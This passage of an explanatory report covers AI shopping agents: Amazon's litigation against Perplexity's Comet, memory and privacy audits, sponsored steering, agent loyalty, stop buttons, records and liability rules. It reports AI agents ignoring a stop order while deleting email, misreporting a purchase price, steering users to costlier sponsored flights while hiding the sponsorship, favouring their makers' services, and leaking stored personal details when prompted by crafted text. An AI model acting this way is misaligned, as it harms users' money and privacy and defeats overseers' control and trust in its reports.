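Amazon objected that Comet worsened the shopping experience, for example by not letting customers add products to existing deliveries. It also objected that Perplexity's terms let the company collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon further accused Perplexity of hiding the agent. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) confirms that Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent.

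Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising and upselling, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts. Amazon disputes this, but it has money at stake. According to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*, Amazon blocked OpenAI's crawlers partly to protect its advertising revenue. In May 2026, Amazon also put its own AI assistant into its search bar. Perplexity has a commercial motive too, since it wants shoppers to start their purchases in its browser.

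In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems, but the appeals court suspended the order and then overturned it on 4 August. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the appeals court held that the shopper is the one who "accesses" Amazon, with the agent as a tool, because only the shopper's browser exchanges data with Amazon. Perplexity's Comet runs on the shopper's computer and sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to click. The court also found that an order against Comet "would impair consumer choice", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports.

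The ruling is narrow. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the outcome could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose company contacts the shop's servers directly. ChatGPT's cloud browser looks much like Comet to a shopper, but it runs on a remote computer, so this decision may protect it less.

The court also left Amazon free to set terms of service for its users, which moves some of the legal risk to the shopper. In a comment on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He worries that people would have to research whether they may visit each website, but he also sees a case for respecting a shop's clearly stated wishes.

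On 10 September, the appeals court left its ruling against Amazon in place. Amazon has since changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Meta's Muse, after Meta refused a request to remove Amazon from the agent. Muse users now see a message that an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

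Amazon's complaints about Muse resemble those about Comet. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and ignores the personal recommendations on Amazon's pages. Meta said at the launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods because it uses them from secure storage. Meta's statement and Amazon's claim about login details could both be true, since a system can store a password without showing it to the model.

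Amazon's strongest argument is that a shop can't apply a mandate, offer a safer checkout or investigate problems if it can't recognise the agent. The six banks want disclosure too. But Perplexity had a practical reason not to label Comet as an agent, because Amazon would have used the label to block it. Visa's signed requests do not remove this conflict, because they also make an agent easier to block. Companies that make agents will have little incentive to identify them until shops offer something in return, such as access under published conditions.

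## Personal data, loyalty and disclosure

A payment mandate limits what an agent can spend, but the agent also needs to know something about the shopper to spend well. As *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) points out, "buy me headphones" gives an agent too little information to choose well. In the flight errand, the agent needs the booking email and does better with the calendar as well. The inbox and calendar also reveal where the traveller banks, which doctors they see and when their home will be empty.

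*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) tested agents in conversations with simulated users. Agents that consulted their memory of earlier sessions gave better answers, but the conversations also revealed more about the user. Filtering what users said reduced this leakage but also removed the improvement in answers.

### Reading only what the errand needs

Scoped access lets an agent see part of an account. If the calendar shows only that the traveller is busy until 8:00 on Friday, the agent can rule out the earliest flight without learning that the appointment is a blood test. One-time access ends when the task is finished, which makes it suitable for sharing a passport scan.

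People seem to want a distinction between one-time and permanent access. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people in the United States about an imaginary assistant. When it needed travel documents from their online storage, participants allowed one-time access in 56% of answers and permanent access in 18%.

Neither control can cover every need in advance. If an airline asks for a frequent-flyer number halfway through a booking, the agent has to request more access. One errand can produce many such requests, so Wu, Yang and colleagues argue that the permission prompts used on phones don't suit agents.

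### What the agent remembers and passes on

An agent's memory saves a traveller from repeating a seat preference on every trip, but it also keeps facts that the traveller mentioned only once. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026 for *FORGETMENOT*. They invented users with 83 kinds of personal detail, including illnesses and family history, and worked these details into ordinary chats without asking the agents to remember anything. ChatGPT kept 81% of the details and Claude kept 31%.

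A page that lists stored memories may leave out a lot. ChatGPT's page showed 40% of the details, while Gemini and Copilot showed none. Specific questions to ChatGPT brought out 71%, but asking in general terms what it remembered brought out only 31%, so a general question is no substitute for a complete list.

Deletion also worked better in some products than in others. ChatGPT revealed a detail in response to 35% of direct questions before the researchers deleted all its stored memories, and 27% afterward. Claude fell from 10% to under 1%, and Gemini from 10% to zero. Copilot barely changed in one round but fell from 33% to 2% in another, so a single test is a poor guide to how reliably a product deletes memories. A model can also guess some details correctly, although the researchers chose unusual values to make this less likely.

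An agent can accidentally save details from text the traveller pastes in. If a clinic's letter says "remember to fast before your blood test", the agent may store the appointment as if the traveller had asked it to. In the audit, cues like this raised the share of details Copilot stored from 40% to 65%. Switching memory off for the errand should prevent this, but the traveller then has to give their seat preference again.

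Stored details can also end up in messages to other people. When Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails, it disclosed 59 of the 83 stored details at least once, including an immigration status and a miscarriage. This proof of concept used text crafted to cause leaks, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary emails.

Telling the agent not to state or presuppose personal attributes may help. In the simulations for *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, this instruction cut leakage to about the level of an agent without memory, with little loss of quality. The agent may not always follow it, so software should also check outgoing messages. That check can easily catch a passport number, but would probably miss an indirect disclosure such as "couldn't come sooner because of the clinic".

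### Inferring or asking

Permission settings cover the data an agent opens, but not what it infers from that data. Joshi gives the example of a scheduling agent that works out a user's medical conditions or financial activity from email, calendar and messages. Regular Tuesday appointments, a pharmacy receipt and a cancelled holiday may be enough, even if none of them is sensitive on its own.

An agent can ask users about their preferences, which is what participants in the 2025 forum wanted. Some evidence also suggests that agents guess badly. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites a benchmark of 31,865 real online shopping sessions in which the best model working from a prompt alone predicted the shopper's next action 11.86% of the time. Predicting the next click is much harder than guessing whether someone likes an aisle seat, so the low score is weak evidence about simple preferences. But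 the models also tended to buy more than the real shoppers did, an error that would cost users money.

### A program that consents for the user

Wu, Yang and colleagues proposed a permission assistant that learns from a user's earlier choices and answers new data requests on the user's behalf. To develop it, they asked each participant to make permission decisions in 20 scenarios from areas such as travel, health and finance. For each piece of data, participants could choose to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it. In five scenarios, the assistant also requested data it didn't need.

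Participants often shared more data than a task required. When they wrongly believed that a task required a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time.

The prediction program combined a language model with a method that looked at what participants with similar past choices had decided. The language model received the person's earlier decisions, age group, education and attitudes to AI and privacy. The combined program correctly predicted 85.1% of 7,563 decisions.

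That result is less impressive than it sounds, because participants had agreed to share in 5,244 of those cases. A program that always shared the data would have been right 69% of the time. Unlike such a program, the assistant recognised most refusals, but it still shared 15.2% of the data that people wanted to withhold, or about 350 items, and withheld 14.8% of the data they were willing to share.

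The errors varied by type of data. The assistant wrongly withheld payment details in 87.5% of the cases where participants would have shared them, which would stop a purchase. For employment details and travel history, it wrongly shared 28.6% of what people wanted to keep private. Accuracy also varied by person, averaging 97.6% for the fifth of users it predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst, who tended to make less consistent choices across areas of life.

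A company could let the assistant decide only when it is confident. Accuracy then rises to 94.4%, but the assistant handles just 26% of requests. Out of every 20 requests, it would decide about five and leave 15 to the user. It would make one mistake in every three or four batches of 20, compared with about three mistakes per batch if it decided every request.

For new users with no earlier decisions, accuracy was 66.9%, slightly below that of always saying yes. Decisions from one to four scenarios raised it to 77.7%.

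Even a perfect score would not show that the user has consented. The test used only "always" and "never" answers, which made up about 45% of responses when the task needed the data. In the other 55%, people wanted the assistant to ask again next time, so a program that decides for them overrides their wishes.

A prediction also counts as correct when it matches a user's mistake, so the program would learn to overshare from people who overshare. Each prediction draws partly on other people's choices. If people with similar habits share their travel history, the assistant may share this user's too. Those choices are weak evidence that this user agreed, though they are a sensible basis for deciding which prompts to show first. Wu, Yang and colleagues want users to be able to revoke permissions and correct the assistant, and they would have it ask the user about uncertain cases.

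### An agent that follows every setting and still steers

Suppose two Friday flights suit the traveller, one for $85 extra and the other for $140. The second airline pays the agent's provider a commission. The agent reads only airline emails, stores nothing and asks before paying. It recommends the $140 flight, and the prompt correctly shows that the price is within the $150 limit. If the traveller approves, they pay $55 more than they needed to, even though the agent has respected every privacy setting and spending control.

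*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models whose instructions suggested, but did not require, that they favour certain airlines. Users asked the models to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poorer.

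The travel blog post *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, from View from the Wing, argues that the models were following instructions, so their choices are not evidence of steering in the products people use. It adds that the cheapest flight is not always the best. The first point is right, and newer models have since replaced those in the test. But the result does suggest that a model's training gives users little protection once its provider asks it to sell sponsored options.

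The models' secrecy is harder to defend. GPT-5.1 left the sponsorship undisclosed in 89% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%. The blog's defense is that users didn't ask about it. But Wu, Liu and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission treats a ranking as potentially deceptive if it looks objective but was secretly influenced by payments.

### How people respond to steering

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested steering on 2,012 regular ebook readers. Each person chose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chat with one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

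| How the service promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, listed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, with persuasion that the model tried to conceal | 40.7% | 9.5% |

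Persuasion had a far larger effect than list position, so a rule against putting sponsored products first would leave most of the problem unaddressed. Labels helped people notice the promotion, but the small drop in how often they chose sponsored products could be due to chance.

It is less clear how much the steering hurt people. When participants could swap their book for $1, those the model had persuaded kept it about as often as the others. The share who kept theirs was about 5 percentage points lower after they learned which books were sponsored. But an ebook that someone only half wants is a small loss, and the result may not apply to a $55 difference in airfare.

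Steering can also happen before the recommendation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines which questions a shopping agent asks. An agent that asks about legroom but never about budget will tend to recommend a more expensive seat, even if everything it says is true. Perplexity once sold "Sponsored Follow-Up Questions" and has reportedly phased them out, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

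An agent can favour one company even when no advertiser is involved. *The Quiet Bundling* reports that when coding agents could choose freely between two companies' AI services, Claude picked Anthropic's more than 80% of the time and Codex picked OpenAI's almost every time. Codex mostly switched when told the rival was better, but Claude did not. The cause may simply be greater familiarity with their own makers' software, but a shopper would still get the same one-sided choice.

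Companies may not notice steering in their own figures. *TourMart* (2026), a paper on commissions in AI travel agents, explains that platforms usually test a message by counting bookings. A message that sells a poor match at a higher commission then looks as successful as one that finds the traveller a better flight. A more useful test would repeat each request with and without the commission and count how often the recommendation changes.

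For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues sent 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI services. The recommended products often changed when they asked again, so outsiders would have to repeat their tests many times. ChatGPT expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini. The audit didn't test whether advertisers benefited. OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026. On 31 August the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits and access to data for researchers.

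### Agents that belong to the user

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue that an agent's disloyalty stems from who controls it. They expect a "platform agent" to serve the platform, because the platform earns money as an intermediary between buyers and sellers. An "agent advocate" would represent only the user, as a lawyer represents a client. It could run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, compare airlines without earning a commission, and keep the user's history away from advertisers.

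Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to win by default, because platforms already have the users and their data. An agent that has spent years learning someone's habits is also hard to replace. They therefore call for public access to computing power and independent models, open technical standards, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out rival agents.

Cost is an obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues accept that, for some time, capable agents will need more computing power than home devices can supply, and an advocate has no advertisers to pay for that computing power. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people offered a median of $5 a month for an AI system's help with a task. Some users may have to choose between a free agent with divided loyalties and a paid one that is loyal to them.

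Owning an agent doesn't make it secure either. OpenClaw was running on Summer Yue's own computer when it deleted her email. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a decentralised system is riskier, and propose credentials for agents and clearinghouses that would check transactions for fraud and manipulation. These would add further costs, and someone would have to supervise the clearinghouses.

Platforms may also offer a better product, since they have more data, engineers and security staff. Hundreds of millions of people already use platform chatbots although alternatives exist. A company that sells loyal agents today could also stop doing so when it needs more revenue. Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents lie on a spectrum, and that moving towards advocates is worthwhile even if few products become full advocates.

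The provider of an independent agent has no motive to steer its choices, but sellers can still influence them. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* cites tests in which shopping agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" but favoured those the platform endorsed. A shop could therefore sell more to independent agents by replacing its advertising labels with a "top pick" badge.

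Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, wants all agents to have a "duty of loyalty", whoever makes them. Its *Building Consumer Agency* distinguishes agents that "work for you" from agents that "work on you". Its Loyal Agents project with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab is developing principles for how agents should disclose incentives, handle conflicts of interest and let users take their preferences to another agent. Consumer Reports also wants to judge agents by measurable results for consumers.

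Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* lists Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Visa among the participants in the project's second workshop. Their involvement makes adoption more likely, but they shouldn't grade themselves. One workshop proposal is to have language models judge agents' trustworthiness. *The Quiet Bundling* suggests caution, since models that designed an evaluation tended to give their own model the most authoritative role.

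The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues for a fiduciary standard, a legal duty to act in the user's interest like the one many financial advisers owe their clients. It adds that if companies object that their systems are too opaque to guarantee loyalty, that is a reason not to release the agents. This argument works well for commissions, which a company can easily disclose or keep out of the model's instructions, but less well for judgements such as whether an earlier flight is worth $55 more, on which two honest human advisers could disagree.

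### Telling the other side

Disclosure matters to the traveller's sister partly because the agent may store any personal news she texts back, and she has no settings page where she can delete it.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. An agent that phones a restaurant to book a table seems to fall under this rule. A single text to the sister from the traveller's own account is a harder case, because she may be dealing with the traveller as much as with the agent.

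California's bot law, passed in 2018, is narrower. It forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. The text to the sister has neither purpose, so the law would not cover it.

The European rule covers contact with people, so it doesn't require an agent that only fills in web forms to identify itself to the shop. The shop's own terms may require it. Joshi asks whether the law or technology could enforce such labels without undermining privacy, anonymity or free expression.

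Disclosure can stop an agent from completing a purchase, since a shop that recognises an agent can refuse it, as Amazon does with Muse. If the cheapest shop charges $40 and the next cheapest $46, a user whose agent is refused by the cheapest either pays $6 more or spends a few minutes buying the product by hand.

Disclosing that it is an agent can also raise the price the shopper pays, especially if the agent reveals other information too. An airline's sales agent that learns of a traveller's $150 cap has a reason to ask for $149 instead of $85. *When Agents Shop for You* studies this problem by having a shopper's agent discuss headphones with a seller's agent. In some cases the shopper's agent knows that the shopper's maximum is $200, and in others it knows only the shopper's profile. Keeping the budget secret may not be enough, because the profile also affects how the agent talks, and a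 seller can use that to estimate what the shopper would pay.

An agent can identify itself without identifying its user. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials that would describe the agent and carry an anonymous identifier, which others could use to trace its actions to a responsible person or company if something went wrong. The airline would then know that the agent was accountable, but would not learn the traveller's income or spending limit. It could still charge all agents more than human visitors, and travellers would discover this only by checking the fare themselves.

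## Records, stopping, undoing and paying for mistakes

Permissions, prompts and spending limits will not catch every mistake, so an agent also needs controls that work while it acts and afterwards. If the agent in the flight errand books the wrong Friday, the traveller has to notice, stop it, find out what it has done, reverse what they can and try to recover the rest of the money.

### Watching and stopping

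A live view shows each step as the agent takes it. The software should build this view from the tool calls, because a model's commentary can leave out failures. The view should also show when the agent last did something. A line reading "last checked 40 minutes ago" would have alerted the Meta employee whose agent silently stopped looking for tickets. A live view doesn't fix mistakes, though, and it helps only if someone is watching.

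A stop button has to work outside the model because an agent may keep acting after the user types an order to stop, as OpenClaw did when it was deleting Summer Yue's email. Pressing the button should end the running program, cancel waiting actions, and withdraw the agent's access to accounts and payment credentials. The button cannot recall a request that an airline has already received.

The damage an agent does before the user stops it depends on the agent's speed and the user's reaction time. An agent that deletes one email a second will delete 120 if the user takes two minutes to notice and stop it. If the software allows only one deletion every ten seconds, the agent will delete 12. Such a limit hardly slows an ordinary errand, which involves only a few consequential actions.

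Stopping can also leave an errand half finished. If the traveller presses the button after the airline has charged $85 but before the agent texts the sister, she may go to the airport on the wrong day. The screen should therefore list which steps the agent completed, which the software cancelled and which have an unknown outcome. Unknown outcomes are the most troublesome, because an agent that retries a payment after the connection broke may pay twice. Payment software can prevent this by attaching the same unique number to both attempts, so the shop recognises the second as a repeat.

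### Records and proof

After a mistake, the user needs to know what happened and why. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), by a British law firm, lists what a provider should be able to reconstruct. The list includes the user's instruction, the permissions in force, the information the agent relied on, its steps, any warning signs, and why it did or did not ask for another confirmation. An entry for the flight errand might read:

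*Tuesday, 14:02. Changed booking to Friday 9:40 and paid $85. Instruction: "Move my flight to Friday morning." Limit: $150. Source: the airline's fare page, copy saved. User approved at 14:01. No free cancellation.*

Ordinary software should write this record, and the agent should not be able to edit it. The record helps the user notice a mistake early and supports a refund claim, but it can't undo the agent's actions.

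It also creates a privacy problem. Ashfords warns that such logs may reveal spending habits or financial vulnerability. In the flight errand, the log could keep a record of the blood test long after the agent has finished with the calendar. A company could store a link to the calendar entry instead of its text, but if the traveller later deleted the entry, the evidence for the agent's choice of flight would be lost too.

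Proof that the agent completed a task should come from the other party, because the agent's own report can be wrong. Operator, for example, misreported the price of the eggs it bought. For the flight, the software can fetch the new booking from the airline, look up the amount charged to the card and compare both with the instruction. A message is harder to verify, because a phone network can confirm that it arrived but not that the sister read it. Even good proof that the agent did something doesn't show that the user wanted it.

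### What can be undone

An undo button can work in two ways. If the software saved the earlier state, it can restore that state, as when a user recovers an email from the bin. Otherwise the agent must make a second transaction that offsets the first, such as returning the jeans, and the result depends on someone else's terms. The table sorts common errands roughly from easiest to hardest to reverse.

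| Errand | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Archive emails | Move them back | Nothing |
| Delete emails | Restore them before the bin empties | Permanent loss after that |
| Add a calendar event | Delete it | Guests have seen the invitation |
| Book a restaurant | Cancel before the deadline | A fee if the user is late |
| Buy jeans online | Return them | Postage and a trip to the post office |
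| Change a flight | Change back, if a seat is left | Another fare difference |
| Buy a non-refundable fare | Ask the airline for an exception | The whole fare |
| Send money to the wrong person | Ask the bank to recover it | Possibly the whole sum |
| Text the sister | Send a correction | What she has read or done |
| Give a passport number to a fake website | Replace the passport | The thief still has the old details |

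An errand can move down the table over time. The jeans are easy to cancel in the first hour, but once the shop has posted them, the user has to send them back. The software should therefore show a deadline beside each action and warn the user before it passes.

An agent can also pay to keep a choice reversible. If a refundable version of an $85 ticket costs $20 more, it is worth buying only when the chance of needing the refund is above about 24% (20 divided by 85). For a $500 ticket with the same surcharge, the threshold is 4%. An agent that always chose the refundable fare would waste money on cheap flights.

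### When a delay can replace a prompt

A cancellation window, unlike an approval prompt, lets the agent go ahead if the user does nothing, as in the countdown that Yan proposed. The company has to hold the action in a queue, prevent the agent from releasing it early, and show the user the full message or order with a notice such as "Sending in ten minutes. Tap to cancel".

The two can be compared using the earlier figures for prompts and guesses for the notice. A prompt took about 8 seconds, worth 4.4 cents, and caught about 60% of unwanted actions. A notice might take 2 seconds to glance at, worth 1.1 cents, and catch 40%. The prompt would then prevent more mistakes but cost 3.3 cents more. If 1% of actions are unwanted, the prompt is better when a mistake would cost more than about $17, and the window is better below that.

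A weekly grocery order suits a window for changes. The agent fills the basket on Monday, the shop packs it on Wednesday, and the user can change it until then. Nobody is waiting for the order, and a mistake such as an extra chicken costs a few dollars. Shoppers seem to value this control. The Payments Association cites research by the payments company Worldpay in which 58% of UK shoppers called the ability to cancel within 24 hours essential.

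If the flight is days away, the agent can hold the text to the sister for ten minutes before sending it. The traveller can use that time to delete "because of the blood test", but if they are in a meeting for those ten minutes, the agent will disclose the test. The software should therefore ask for approval before sending a message that mentions health, and use the delay for messages that only give arrival times.

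With flights, the window for cancelling can come after the purchase. US rules require airlines to hold a fare or allow free cancellation for 24 hours on tickets booked at least a week before departure, so the agent can secure a scarce seat at once and the traveller can still change their mind. A traveller switching from a flight this Thursday to one this Friday would not qualify, because departure is less than a week away, so the agent should ask before paying.

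An agent should wait for the user's explicit approval before it sends a passport number to an unfamiliar website or money to a new payee. Giving the user a window to object is a poor substitute, because a missed notice could cause a loss that nobody can repair.

### The user did authorise the agent

When a shop refuses to take back something an agent bought by mistake, someone has to bear the loss. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026) compares an agent to a person who has borrowed the user's credit card. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still treats the purchase as authorised. Lawmakers wrote the rules on unauthorised payments mainly to deal with theft, whereas the user chose to give the agent access.

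In the United States, a shopper usually can't get out of an AI agent's purchase by arguing that no human agreed to it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 covers any "electronic agent", a program that acts without a person reviewing what it does. According to Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents*, 52 states and territories have enacted the act, and a deal made by such a program binds the user as if the user had made it.

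The Act may still let the shopper reverse a transaction in one case, when the shop fails to follow a security procedure that both had agreed on. For example, if the shop has agreed to confirm any order above $100 but accepts a $140 order from the agent without asking, the shopper could have grounds to recover the excess. But ten pairs of jeans at $10 each would not trigger the check, and few shoppers have such an agreement with a shop. A payment mandate that the shop has promised to check might count as one.

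Whether the bank must refund the payment is a separate question, which depends on whether the agent's payment was unauthorised. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that US law generally limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised payments to $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, if the consumer notifies the bank properly.

For debit cards and bank transfers, the federal rule is Regulation E. Under *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. The definition in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or password, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make them.

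"Person" here means a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. Evotek's *Navigating Agentic Commerce* therefore describes the exception's application to agents as unclear. But this uncertainty may not help the shopper much. If the agent is only a tool, the shopper initiated the transfer, so it was not unauthorised. The appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity treated a shopping agent as the user's tool, although the court was applying a computer hacking law. If the company behind the agent initiated the transfer, the exception applies because the shopper gave that organisation access. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) reaches the same practical result: once a consumer has handed over credentials, the law presumes that the transfer was authorised, even if the consumer never intended what the agent did.

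The exception also matters for the design of a stop button. Pressing stop in the agent's app does not notify the bank, so if the agent still has access, later transfers may still count as authorised until the user contacts the bank. A company could offer to send that notice when the user presses the button.

Goodwin writes that a credit card payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably includes an agent that exceeded its instructions. But the cardholder may dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. A shopper who refuses ten pairs of jeans therefore has a better chance of recovering the money with a credit card than with a debit card.

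According to Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, courts have not settled how product liability, consumer protection and agency law apply to AI. Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes, reports that the Center for Data Innovation asked the CFPB in March 2026 to change Regulation E so that people who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors fixed.

### The position in Britain

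British regulators have been clearest about businesses that use agents to deal with customers. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

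This guidance helps a traveller when an airline's agent wrongly refuses a refund. It also covers businesses that provide an agent as a service. The CMA's example is a deal-comparison agent, whose results should match what the customer asked for. The guidance does not settle who pays when a customer's own agent orders ten pairs of jeans from a shop that did nothing wrong.

The shopper may not need to show that anyone was at fault to return the jeans, because UK law generally lets people cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery if they change their mind. This right does not cover flights or hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so the traveller depends on the airline's terms.

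Payments raise a similar difficulty to the American one. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, writes that payment providers generally bear the cost of unauthorised transactions, but that it is unclear what counts as "unauthorised" when a user gives an agent £100 a month to spend without approving individual purchases. In July 2026 the Treasury opened a consultation on how the rules on consent, authentication and liability should adapt, according to Linklaters.

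In November, the FCA said it expects financial firms to work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). It also asked them to consider whether to accept payments from agents at all, and what liabilities doing so could create. Companies that call themselves technology providers may still need authorisation, and the FCA has said it will intervene against unauthorised services if necessary. The Payments Association expects FCA policy statements, and possibly rule changes, only in 2027 and 2028.

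### What card companies promise

American Express has gone further than the law requires. In April 2026 it announced that it would protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error. Its *The next generation of commerce* limits this protection to US credit cards and registered agents. The agent must send American Express a statement, confirmed by the customer, of what they wanted, and the purchase must differ from that statement. The customer must also try to return the goods first, if possible.

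If the confirmed statement was "one pair, blue, size 32", the ten pairs should qualify. If it was "jeans, $100 in total", they probably would not, because the agent did what the statement said. American Express warns that it may reject claims based on subjective wishes such as "best" or "really nice". The cover pays for the purchase price and reasonable charges that result directly from the error, so it would not compensate the traveller for a text that revealed the blood test.

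It is unclear how much of this protection customers can use. Under the terms, it was coming "in the future", and American Express was still developing its specification for registering agents. But by 12 November, Kiplinger was calling American Express the only credit card provider that offered protection against incorrect AI purchases. OpenAI promises that ChatGPT Wallet preserves a card's existing protections, but if those exclude an agent's mistake, the shopper gets no extra cover.

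Visa's rules have included agents by name since at least April, according to FBT Gibbons, another law firm. But card networks still had no category for a purchase an agent makes days after the user's instruction. They treat a payment as initiated either by the customer, who is expected to take part, or by a merchant the customer has already dealt with. When an agent buys jeans at 3 a.m. from a shop it found itself, the payment fits neither description.

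### Who should pay

One argument for making users pay for mistakes is that only they know what they want. Users who bear the loss have a reason to write "one pair", set a low spending cap and read the notices. Kiplinger recommends giving the agent a separate bank account with a limited balance, which caps the loss whoever is legally liable. But users miss many mistakes even when a prompt shows the mistake, and they can't inspect or repair the model. It is therefore reasonable for them to pay when they change their minds or make a vague request, but not when the agent ignores a clear one.

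The agent's provider can correct an error for all its users at once. Having to pay for errors gives it a reason to test the agent and make it ask the user when an instruction is ambiguous. Ashfords objects that making providers pay for every unexpected outcome could make useful automation uneconomic. The cost may be manageable for small purchases. If one order in 200 goes wrong and each mistake leaves an unrecovered loss of $20, full cover costs 10 cents per order. False claims could cost far more. If one customer in 50 dishonestly demanded a refund on a $60 order, the cost would be $1.20 per order. Providers that offer refunds therefore need a reliable record of what the user told the agent to do, and they may also respond to the risk of claims by showing more prompts than users will read.

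Shops can see the basket, so they can easily ask whether the customer wants ten pairs. Making shops pay for agents' mistakes would encourage them to ask and to make returns easier. It would also encourage them to block agents, as some already do, and a small shop can do little about an error that began in another company's model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects dissatisfied users to return goods and dispute charges anyway, which leaves shops with part of the loss by default.

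Banks and card companies can spread losses over millions of customers, and people already know to call them. Fortune (2026) reports that American Express expects agents to improve, and expects customers to buy more on its network if they feel protected. A bank that doesn't stand to gain in this way might decline agents' payments, since it can't see which items make up the total. Freshfields (2026) discusses extending the British model for payment scams, in which the sending and receiving payment companies each pay half of a refund of up to £85,000. It warns that the potential losses could be large because agents act quickly and at scale, and suggests that banks share the risk with agent developers by contract.

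Such contracts suggest a workable way to divide losses. When a purchase departs from a clear, recorded instruction, the card issuer or bank could refund the customer first, then recover the money from whichever company was at fault. The provider would pay if its agent ordered ten pairs instead of one, and the shop would pay if it had promised to check the quantity and did not. Customers would not have to work out which company was responsible, which could be difficult because, as Ashfords warns, every contract in the chain may assign responsibility to someone else. The user would still bear the cost of an incomplete instruction.

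## How companies use public input in product design

The law and card contracts determine who pays for some of an agent's mistakes, but companies choose most defaults. A company can ask the public what those defaults should be. It can rarely use the answers directly, because people say what they want in general terms and developers must write rules for specific situations.

### Turning one finding into a default

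Participants in the 2025 forum preferred that an agent ask about their cultural norms rather than infer them from location or language data. A company applying this to messages in Hindi could have the agent ask the user whether to use the respectful *aap* or the familiar *tum*.

The company first needs a question it can act on. Nearly everyone would say yes to "Should agents respect culture?", so the answer wouldn't help designers choose between options. It is more useful to ask what the agent should do before it writes to someone in Hindi for the first time. It could ask the user which form of "you" to use, use the formal *aap* with everyone, or infer the usual form from the user's earlier messages. The last option matters because the forum's published finding mentions only inference from location and language data. A user's old messages to a sister are much better evidence of how the siblings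 talk, but the agent has to read them. The survey should explain this, and also that answering the agent takes a few seconds each time.

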